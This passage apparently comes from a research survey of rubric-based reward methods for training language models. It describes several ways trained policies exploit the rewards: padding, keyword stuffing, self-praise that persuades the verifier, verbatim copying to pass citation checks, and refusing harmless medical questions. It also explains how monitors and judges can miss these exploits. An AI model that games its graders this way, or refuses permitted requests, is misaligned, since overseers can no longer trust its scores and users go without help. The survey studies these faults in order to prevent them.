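If the judge confirms both, a repair agent makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones, in this case by adding a check on the extra fact. The verifier then regrades the same answer. The repair is accepted only if the answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer approves the change. The reviewer checks that the repair caused the failure, that the other valid criteria remain, and that the new rubric still allows other kinds of correct answers. The attacks continue for up to seven rounds but stop early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair.

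The wording of a repair affects what it rewards. The criterion "States that Paris is in Europe" would reward a fact the user did not ask for, while "does not place Paris outside Europe" only discourages the mistake. Neither would catch a false population figure. Most repairs seem to sharpen existing criteria rather than add prohibitions, since the average JudgeBench rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. In another of the paper's examples, a criterion asked for a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct definition must include, and the repair added those details.

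Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. A rubric is correct on a pair if it gives the better answer the higher score, and a tie counts as half correct.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 70.11% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 72.11% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 73.97% |
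| RubricArmor, defects described but no answer written | 71.69% |
| RubricArmor, answers written without a deliberate defect | 72.80% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

The version that only describes possible defects most closely resembles asking a model for pitfalls. It scored 1.6 points higher on average than the direct rubrics, but accuracy fell from 74.67% to 69.08% on a set that tests subtle departures from instructions. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalise valid answers. Both reduced versions also skipped the judge's confirmation, so the comparison does not show how much of the full method's advantage comes from that check.

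On JudgeBench, RubricArmor gained 11.5 points when Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics but only 0.9 with the stronger GLM-5.1. The direct rubrics from GLM-5.1 already reached 85.4%. A criterion on JudgeBench can state the correct answer, so part of the larger gain may come from correcting those answers rather than from finding new kinds of failure. On the set about subtle departures from instructions, RubricArmor still gained 5.4 points with GLM-5.1.

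### The effect on trained policies

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with GRPO on 2,000 user prompts and measured each in five ways. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model.

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
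|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

The paper reports the first row's gain of 8.7 points over the original model as a relative improvement of 55.83%. RubricArmor's margin over the best competing rubric in each of the 15 combinations ranged from −0.4 to +1.6 points and averaged 0.7. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone can shift a 25% win rate by about 1.5 points, which makes the consistency of the results better evidence than any single margin.

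RubricArmor scored best on every measure that adjusts for length or style, which Yang and colleagues take as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. On HealthBench's hard subset, RubricArmor raised communication quality for all three models, while *Chasing the Tail* slightly lowered it for all three. But the experiments did not directly measure faults such as false claims.

The search for failure modes runs once per prompt, before training. With about 4.5 criteria per rubric, a round with one attack and one repair takes roughly 13 model calls, so seven rounds take about 90, not counting retries. For 2,000 prompts, that is at most about 180,000 calls, though in practice more than half of the prompts stop before the seventh round. Training for three passes with eight answers per prompt needs 216,000 verdicts on rubrics of that length, so preparing the rubrics could nearly double the total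 number of calls.

### Failures that an attacker can overlook

An attacker may miss exploits that a trained policy finds. RubricArmor accepts only attacks that get a perfect score, but a policy can exploit a rubric with a much lower score. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong verifier still met fewer than half of the presence-based criteria. It had gained by collecting easy points, which an attack on the whole rubric might not reveal.

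The judge must also find that a defect substantially harms the answer. Placing Paris in Asia meets that standard, but a few unnecessary paragraphs may not, even though padding is among the most common effects of rubric training. The same underlying model also serves as attacker, judge, repair agent and reviewer. If it treats a false medical claim as true, it is unlikely to propose that claim as a defect or confirm it as one. Yang and colleagues warn that the judge's mistakes can carry over into the repaired rubric.

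Even a successful repair may have little effect on the reward. With 4.66 equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails only the new check keeps about 79% of the reward, as it would if it failed any other single criterion. ProRubric's failure clauses, which also exist before training, instead remove the credit for a whole dimension.

A direct test would be to train a policy on the repaired rubrics, collect its worst high-scoring answers, and count how many of their faults the attacker had found. Yang and colleagues report no such test. Other methods add criteria during training because some faults appear only then.

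### Experts as authors of negative criteria

Experts may predict failures better than a language model does. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, all written by people without help from a language model. One person drafted each rubric, a second reviewed it with the first, and a third checked the result independently. These experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists in them. Their negative criteria target likely mistakes such as false statements, digressions and verbosity.

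Generated pitfalls carry smaller penalties, relative to rewards, than the negative criteria in ResearchRubrics and PRBench. ResearchRubrics deducts 1 point for a minor fault, 2 or 3 for a significant error, and 4 or 5 for an error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning. The most important requirement also earns at most 5 points, and PRBench's scale is likewise symmetrical. The instructions of Gunjal and colleagues limited the penalty for a pitfall to 2 points, however dangerous it was, while an essential fact was worth 5.

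Sharma and colleagues also had a language model expand the experts' criteria with qualifiers and examples. Agreement between model judges and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, where 1 is perfect. Short examples within the experts' own criteria instead raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers suggest that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. They give no separate figures for negative criteria, where a small change in wording can reverse the verdict.

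Training results do not yet favour rubrics written by experts. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench prompts, physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers and 32.0% for those it wrote without them. The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, because the test used rubrics from the same source. They also contain a larger share of negative criteria than model-written rubrics usually do. But the comparison replaced the whole rubric, and the judge gave a single overall score, so the experts' negative criteria may have helped while other differences cancelled the gain. An experiment that changed only who wrote the negative criteria would show whether the experts' are better for training.

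In ResearchRubrics, experts could penalise verbosity, but longer reports from two of the three systems still tended to score higher, with correlations between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra information in longer reports, but say that only an experiment that varies length while keeping the information constant could rule out a bias towards length.

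## Adding criteria for failures seen during training

A rubric written before training covers only the faults its author expects. As the policy changes over hundreds or thousands of steps, it may develop faults the rubric doesn't cover. Several methods therefore have a language model read the policy's latest answers during training and write new criteria for the faults it finds.

### Why a fixed rubric goes stale

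Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive a limit on how far missing criteria can mislead training. They treat an answer's true quality as the points from the rubric's criteria plus the points from criteria that the rubric lacks. One step of their proof shows that the average update differs from the ideal one by at most:

G × s

Here G measures how strongly answer probabilities respond to changes in the policy's parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the missing points across answers. The paper's final result replaces s with the total weight of the missing criteria, which s cannot exceed.

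That weight stays the same throughout training, but s changes with the share of answers that have the fault. Suppose a rubric lacks an 8-point penalty for copying text from a source. While no answer copies, s is 0 and the gap does no harm. When 2% of answers copy, s is 1.1 points, and when 50% do, it is 4 points. Once every answer copies, s is 0 again, because the penalty would lower every score by the same amount. It is therefore best to add a criterion while the fault it penalizes is still spreading.

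### How DR Tulu updates its rubrics

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, train an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, a language model writes a first set of criteria for each question from search results. These criteria stay in the rubric permanently. Each time the question comes up in training, the system also does the following:

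1. The policy searches the web and writes eight answers.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the answers, their search results and the current rubric, and writes up to five new criteria, positive or negative.
3. GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The system drops every added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

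The instructions to GPT-4.1 restrict negative criteria to "active mistakes" rather than missing features. They also forbid mirrored pairs of criteria, such as one that rewards clear explanations and another that penalises unclear ones. When the answers show a systematic failure, the instructions call for more negative criteria.

The paper gives copying as an example of such a failure. DR Tulu also receives a separate citation reward, which depends partly on whether the cited passages support each claim. A sentence copied word for word from its source easily passes that check, so the policy can raise its reward without explaining or combining anything. A negative criterion against copying can offset this gain. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the policy copied before and after such a criterion was added.

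The verifier's prompt doesn't make clear whether a high score on a negative criterion means that the answer has the fault or avoids it. The verifier has to rate how "appropriate" the answer is "based on the given criterion", with no special instruction for criteria that describe faults. For a criterion such as "conflates correlation with causation", a verifier might give a high score to an answer that avoids the mistake. A negative weight would then turn that score into a penalty for the better answer.

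The negative criteria worked as intended in a small demonstration. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request, to write a survey of a method that combines language models with search. The initial rubric had one criterion, which required the answer to mention the first paper on the method. Some answers consisted of Python code, which the rubric did not forbid. With evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 added criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became less common than in a run with the fixed rubric.

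The main experiments do not isolate the effect of negative criteria. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. In a separate comparison, removing all the evolving criteria, both positive and negative, lowered the average over three of these benchmarks by up to 2 points. The gap widened during training, which Shao and colleagues attribute to new knowledge the policy found through its searches. If so, much of the benefit would come from positive criteria.

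### When a suppressed fault loses its criterion

This pruning rule tends to remove negative criteria that work. If none of the eight answers commits the fault, or all eight do, the scores have zero variance and the system drops the criterion. The table shows the probability of this happening each time the question comes up, assuming that answers commit the fault independently and the verifier makes no mistakes.

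| Share of answers with the fault | Chance that the criterion is dropped |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 66% |

DR Tulu went through its training questions about 14 times. If a fault stays in 10% of answers, its criterion has only a 6% chance of surviving five passes. The criterion must also rank among the top five by standard deviation. A fault in one of eight answers gives a standard deviation of 0.33, while a criterion that splits the answers evenly gives 0.5. A style criterion that splits the answers evenly can therefore displace one against a rare but dangerous mistake.

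Dropping the criterion does no immediate harm, since GRPO cancels out a penalty that applies to every answer or to none. If the fault returns later, GPT-4.1 can write the criterion again, and the new version takes effect in the same step. But GPT-4.1 has to detect the fault again first, whereas a criterion kept in the rubric would check for it every time. Shao and colleagues justify the pruning by the lack of "discriminative value" and do not address whether a fault might return.

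In a similar case, they switched off the citation reward in their main run after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and slowed training. Citation quality later dropped, and they switched the reward back on at step 3,350. In a separate test, runs with and without this reward performed about equally well, so its absence may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, a reward that has stopped improving may be preventing a decline.

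One remedy would be to keep retired negative criteria in a separate list, check them occasionally, such as on every fourth visit, and restore any that an answer violates. This would require far fewer verdicts than checking them on every visit.

Faults that all the answers share are harder to deal with. The instructions tell GPT-4.1 to leave out criteria that apply equally to every answer, so it should not propose a criterion against padding if all eight answers are padded. This gap is serious because rubric training often makes nearly all of a policy's answers longer.

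### Comparing the policy with its earlier self

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, can detect a shared fault because it also uses answers from another version of the policy. At each step, it forms eight pairs of answers for each prompt, with one answer from the current policy and the other from either the untrained policy or the previous step's policy. o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric misses, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into criteria. Another prompt merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.

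If training has made all the current answers padded, comparing them with the untrained policy's answers can reveal the padding. A criterion against padding can then be added to the rubric, but GRPO can act on it only when some of the current answers are less padded than others.

OnlineRubrics discards the new criteria after each step, so they never need pruning, but o3-mini has to find every fault again. All new weights must be positive, so a fault becomes a criterion that rewards avoiding it, such as "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

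Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. The table shows win rates on two public benchmarks, in which another model compares answers without using a rubric.

| Training rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
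| Human-written, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the untrained policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The human-written rubrics appear to add 16 points on AlpacaEval, but the gain disappears after adjusting for length. OnlineRubrics keeps a gain of 2 to 3 points after the adjustment. The version that compares against the untrained policy has the best adjusted score, as expected if the comparison exposes padding, but its 1.1-point lead over the other version is too small to be reliable.

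New criteria can also weaken existing penalties. In one published example, a chemist asks for an economical way to make a compound. The human-written rubric has 51 positive points and deducts 10 for a geometrically impossible molecule. OnlineRubrics adds 13 criteria worth 43 points. One rewards a concise answer and another rewards using a single language throughout, but most reward further content. A response can earn 10 points by including instructions for monitoring the reaction, purifying the product, using an alternative route and scaling up, which is enough to cancel the penalty for the impossible molecule.

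### Remembering earlier failures

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that keeps a record of past faults and earlier attempts to fix them. After each step, one model examines every answer for signs of reward hacking and flaws in the rubric that may have encouraged it. Another model summarises these reports, retrieves the last four summaries and searches the older records for similar cases. It then edits the rubric by adding, rewording, reweighting, merging, splitting or deleting criteria.

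In one medical case, a user who had missed a dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, asked whether to double the next one. The policy refused to advise and told the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist. Three criteria rewarded this caution. The memory showed that an earlier penalty for refusals had led to overly direct answers about risky doses, so AMARIS instead reduced the reward for general safety language and added two criteria. One gives 0.9 points for standard advice that includes warning signs, and the other deducts 0.75 for refusing a harmless question without offering a next step or a medical reason. The later answer told the user not to double the dose.

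In another case, AMARIS avoids DR Tulu's pruning problem. The policy had learned to write exactly three short bullet points when asked, so the criterion for this format no longer separated its answers. AMARIS lowered the criterion's weight from 1.00 to 0.25 but kept it as a safeguard. The criterion has no effect on the update while every answer complies, but an answer that breaks the format still loses points.

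AMARIS can raise or lower penalties, but in the paper's printed cases it changes only one, reducing the penalty for decorative emoji from −4 to −2.

Of the 1,200 updates, 334 mainly responded to bad behaviour. Wu and colleagues classified the main fault in each of these, and the table shows how often it was one of three of the six faults.

| Training steps | Padding | Refusing harmless requests | Keyword stuffing |
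|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | 31 | 20 | 12 |
| 81–160 | 22 | 18 | 6 |
| 161–240 | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| 241–320 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 321–400 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Keyword stuffing, which inserts relevant terms without using them in the reasoning, declined, then rose slightly. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that it can return in new forms, but the numbers are too small to establish that and reflect only what the analysing models noticed. AMARIS can also delete criteria against reward hacking. The average number of these criteria rose from 2.75 to 3.80 by the middle of training, then fell to 2.05.

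Memory made the edits more consistent. Across three subjects, AMARIS reversed an edit within eight steps 75 times with memory and 118 times without it. Memory also improved the trained policy, as the following scores for Qwen2.5-7B show.

| Rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Updated without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
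| Updated with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |
| Final rubric from the memory run, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |

The last row weakens the case for changing a rubric during training, because a fixed rubric did almost as well once it contained the criteria that AMARIS had found in an earlier run. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right criteria rather than from when they are introduced. The remaining gap is at most 0.4 points, which is smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of AMARIS on all three benchmarks, so it gives only weak support to Wu and colleagues' suggestion that different stages of training need different criteria.

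### From an observed exploit to a criterion

The table lists faults that appeared in training and the criteria written in response.

| Observed behaviour | Criterion added | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Python code in place of a survey (Shao and colleagues) | Penalises irrelevant code | Fewer answers with code |
| The same equation under several answer headings (Wu and colleagues) | Rewards exactly one complete answer block | A later answer gives one final answer |
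| Refusal to answer a harmless medical question (Wu and colleagues) | Penalises refusal without a next step or medical reason | A later answer gives standard advice |
| Switching languages within an answer (Rezaei and colleagues) | Rewards one consistent language | None reported |

The repeated equation came from three criteria that rewarded, respectively, an answer block, its completeness and its heading. AMARIS merged them into one criterion with the same total weight. It gives only one pair of answers as evidence for this change and one for the change in refusals, which is not enough to show how common either fault was afterwards.

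Rezaei and colleagues also describe an exploit from an earlier project, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). The model began to praise its own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the verifier to accept that the advice was relevant. Rezaei and colleagues argue that generic criteria tend to miss exploits that take a different form on each prompt. But a single fixed criterion can cover self-praise on every prompt, so evolving criteria are more useful for faults tied to one question, such as an impossible molecule.

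RLAC goes further and looks for a fault in each answer. As Shao and colleagues describe it, the method trains a critic to pick out a claim that is probably wrong, and that claim then serves as a criterion. This could make checking accuracy much faster, since a biography with 60 claims would need one check instead of 60. But if that one check decides the reward, further errors don't lower it. The critic also improves through training, whereas DR Tulu, OnlineRubrics and AMARIS rely on fixed models to detect new faults.

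### The costs of a changing rubric

When the rubric changes, rewards from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Suppose an answer meets four of five equally weighted criteria and scores 0.8. If the system then drops two criteria that every answer meets and adds two that this one fails, the same answer scores 0.4. GRPO is unaffected because it compares answers to the same prompt under the same rubric. But a falling reward curve could mean either that the policy is getting worse or that the rubric is getting stricter.

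Developers therefore need a fixed test alongside the changing reward. Rezaei and colleagues measured progress with human-written rubrics that never included the new criteria. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward did not always score best on external benchmarks.

Another option is to use one run to discover criteria and then train a fresh copy of the policy on the final rubric, as in the last row of the AMARIS table. This makes rewards comparable again and lets people review the whole rubric before the second run. But it roughly doubles the compute needed for training, and the second policy may find exploits that the first did not.

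Examining the answers also takes a lot of compute. AMARIS used about 2.7 million tokens per step for analysis and updates, or roughly 1.1 billion over 400 steps. Running this work in parallel with training added about 5% to the training time, compared with 92% when training had to wait for each update. The parallel version scores some answers with a rubric that is one update old, but this changed the benchmark results by 0.4 points at most.

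All these methods depend on a model that can recognise the fault, but it does not always have to be stronger than the model being trained. When Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started, both wrote the evolving criteria and scored the answers, 1,000 steps of training still added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT models did this work. But benchmark gains do not measure how many new faults the model missed, including false claims that it classifies as true.

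## Guarding against failures that nobody has named

Adding criteria during training works only if some model notices the fault and describes it. Other safeguards don't require a description of the fault, but some of them detect only cases where the verifier misapplies the rubric. A policy can pass these checks while its answers get worse in a way that no criterion covers.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

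Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a way to tell when to stop training without paying three frontier models to grade every checkpoint. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy answers a prompt with how it would answer if it could read the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds these answers with the rubric in view and with the prompt alone:

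gap = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the answer's tokens. If ℓ is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, so hiding the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less probable. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

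The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each of the four main runs. Both curves mostly rise, so the timing of their peaks is a better test of whether they track each other. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training verifier's score always peaked at or near the end. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared policies of three sizes, all trained in medicine with the weak verifier. Stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, and stopping at the verifier's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Both losses are small, so a better stopping point would have improved these runs only slightly.

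The gap is computed without a verifier, so it can reveal verifier error but not a fault that the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, although rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

The gap can miss failures because its target is the answers written with the rubric in view. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that these answers stayed good throughout training, but they graded them on that same rubric. In medicine with the weak verifier, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83, while answers written without the rubric never exceeded 0.38. The instructions tell the policy to remain truthful but don't mention length. A model that tries to meet two dozen criteria at once may well write a long and crowded answer, and any move towards such answers would register as progress.

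### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, changes the reward instead of monitoring it. The method is based on the idea that a fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. For example, a policy can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. At every training step, the method therefore removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt in that step. The verifier still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

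The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on HealthBench's hard subset or on ResearchQA. The table shows the policy's average scores between steps 400 and 600 for each share of criteria dropped.

| Policy | Medicine, none | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
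| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in medicine are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1, no better than the run without dropout. Most settings had only one run. The science gains with the largest model are more convincing because they are large.

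Dropout mainly slows the decline in scores during training. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, well before step 400. Stopping at those peaks would have given higher scores than dropout's late averages of 30.1 and 57.4. But knowing when to stop requires a trustworthy score, and dropout is useful when none is available.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria restate one requirement, dropping half the criteria independently removes all three only about one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. The paper reports that it beats ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six settings. The largest gain is in the medical setting with repeated runs, but in the earlier pair of runs there, Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout (25.1 versus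 26.2).

The stronger judge uses the benchmarks' own criteria, none of which appear in the training rubrics, so its score could in principle fall because of a fault that the training rubric omits. But those criteria also mostly reward content. The policy that Ryu and colleagues trained with the standard reward gained coverage on HealthBench and ResearchQA while losing most rubric-free comparisons. A higher score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that dropout reduces padding or false claims.

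The clearest benefit of dropping criteria was lower verifier error. In science with the largest model, dropping half the criteria reduced the share that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected from 37.3% to 29.5%. The paper breaks down results by criterion only for those with positive weights, so it does not show what happened to penalties.

There is also little reason to expect dropout to help with faults the rubric omits. A rubric with no criterion for invented citations still has none after some criteria are dropped. The paper's derivation shows that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout only scales every answer's expected advantage by the same factor, so extra content that earned points before still earns them on average. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's defects unrepaired.

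Dropout can weaken protection against a named fault. For example, a criterion against an overdose is absent from half of the updates. The paper suggests exempting essential criteria from dropout but did not test this.

### Terms that apply to the whole answer

A reward can also include a judgment of everything in the answer, whether or not a criterion mentions it. MetaRubric, the method of Fan and Yoon, has two such terms:

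rubric reward = min(rubric score, support) × (1 + quality) / 2

Support measures how well the permitted evidence backs the answer's claims as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality is the lowest of three scores, for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question meets every criterion, but an invented guideline lowers its support to 0.6 and padding lowers its concision to 0.5. Its reward is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 instead of 1.

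Both terms penalize some bad answers too little. The cap has no effect until support falls below the rubric score, so an answer that scores 0.4 on the rubric can let its support drop from 1 to 0.5 without lowering its reward. The quality factor can at most halve the reward, so a thoroughly padded answer with a rubric score of 0.9 still gets 0.45, more than a focused answer that scores 0.4. Every variant in Fan and Yoon's ablations kept the quality factor, so its contribution is unknown.

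MetaRubric also has a small model answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's response. This reveals missing information even when the judge overlooks the omission, but a padded or partly false response can pass.

Ryu and colleagues' method, FORK, works sentence by sentence. It calls the usual rubric score recall and adds precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. To decide what is necessary, a judge matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one point of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that address it, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets. The reward in its simplest form is the harmonic mean:

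reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a ten-sentence answer with six necessary and correct sentences and a recall of 0.80 receives a reward of 0.69. If it adds five sentences, and only one is useful and raises recall to 0.85, precision falls from 6/10 to 7/15 and the reward falls to 0.60. The same addition would have raised the standard reward.

On medical prompts, FORK shortened the average answer from 9,195 to 3,533 characters, while recall fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. The full method had a rubric-free win rate of 68.0%, compared with 44.0% for a variant that asked the judge directly whether each sentence was necessary and did not divide credit.

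Ryu and colleagues also replaced the two general checks with criteria naming specific faults, which a model wrote for each prompt before training. The policy trained on these criteria did far worse than FORK under the original judge instructions but slightly better under the second judge prompt (88.6% against 84.8%). Whether general checks work better than specific ones therefore depends on the judge's instructions, although the policy trained on specific criteria wrote answers nearly twice as long.

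Length adjustment is the simplest whole-answer term. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and HealthBench Professional as examples of evaluations that now penalise long answers. HealthBench Professional deducts about 1.5 points per 500 characters, which might be too little to change what a policy learns. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong verifier, rubric satisfaction rose by 13.5 points and answers grew by 3,692 characters. The adjustment would have deducted 10.9 points for that growth, so the trained model's answers would still have scored higher on average.

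The table applies the definitions of these terms to four changes in an answer.

| Change | MetaRubric | FORK | Length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sentence cites an invented guideline | Lower if the judge doubts the claim and support falls below the rubric score | Lower, because no criterion needs the sentence | Slightly lower |
| The invented guideline appears in the sentence with the dose | Same as above | Lower only if the judge doubts the claim | Almost unchanged |
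| The answer repeats true advice | Lower if concision is the lowest quality score | Lower | Lower |
| The answer adds a useful warning that the rubric omits | Unchanged if the judge finds it relevant and concise | Lower | Slightly lower |

FORK can penalise an invented citation without detecting that it is false, which matters when the verifier cannot search. For the same reason, it penalises good content that the rubric's author forgot. It also doesn't weight failures by severity, so a dangerous dose and a redundant sentence each count as one failed sentence.

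### Checks outside the reward

Criteria held out from training can reveal damage that the reward misses, but only if they measure something the reward doesn't. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores fell on HealthBench's general physician-consensus criteria but rose on its conversation-specific criteria, although neither set was used in training. Even the general criteria cover only what physicians thought of in advance.

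Comparing the trained policy with the untrained model without a rubric requires less foresight. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make this comparison throughout training. In all four runs, the trained policy kept winning on completeness, but its win rate fell below 50% on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. Judging each quality separately is more informative than collecting a single overall preference, because a judge may let completeness outweigh everything else.

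Such a comparison can still miss a planted exploit. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues' environment, one policy learned to praise its own answers while training on instruction following. Its score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model comparing the answers may share the preference that the policy exploited.

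Using a different judge with the same rubric is a weaker check because it can expose only verifier error. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash both supplied the reward and evaluated the result. Its average score on 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 when graded by Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0.772 to 0.795 when graded by GPT-5.4-mini, an independent judge. GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, so the smaller gain could come from the answers rather than the judge.

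Reading samples of a model's answers can reveal faults that no score was designed to measure. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut that might explain the change, and searches for the step at which it began. The agent sees the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the bias that the researchers planted. It detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its best version's estimate of the starting step differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation failed to detect hacking in three of the six. However, each run had only one planted bias, and real training may produce several faults at once.

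People can make the same comparison, but small samples are likely to reveal only common faults. A reader who checks 30 answers has a 96% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one answer in ten, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that occurs in one in a hundred. Reading the highest-scoring answers first improves the odds of finding faults that raise the reward. The reader also has to recognise the fault, and spotting an invented guideline may require a specialist with time to look it up.

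The evidence for these checks comes from small open models rather than commercial products. The largest model trained had 32 billion parameters, even though Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes work from an internship at ByteDance.

### When the judge becomes the target

A rubric-free judge has biases of its own, which is an objection to using it as the reward even if it notices what the rubric misses. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on human preferences can learn unintended ones, such as favoring flattery. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues add that a single overall score misleads training once the policy learns to exploit the score's blind spots, and they present rubrics as the remedy.

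Ryu and colleagues tried this kind of reward. Their judge compared each new answer with one from the untrained model and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The resulting policy won 65.4% of medical comparisons, almost as many as FORK, and 80.8% under the second judge prompt. But its rubric coverage rose only from 22.6% before training to 27.5%, compared with 35.7% under the standard reward. These results show no collapse, though the run lasted only about 290 steps and the main evaluation judge's instructions stressed similar qualities. Liu and colleagues trained non-reasoning judges to give overall scores, and all of these judges led to reward hacking.

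Keeping the holistic judge for evaluation greatly reduces the optimization pressure on it. The judge would score all 153,600 training answers if it were the reward in a run like those of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but it would make only one decision if it were a monitor used to choose among the 19 checkpoints of a run like Mahmoud and colleagues'. Some pressure remains if developers keep revising the rubric until the judge approves, so they would need to change the judge or its instructions from time to time and compare its verdicts with people's.

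A monitor also cannot repair the reward. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the loss occurred within the first 50 of 300 steps. Stopping at the first warning would have abandoned most of the training, and the developer would have had to change the criteria or aggregation and restart.
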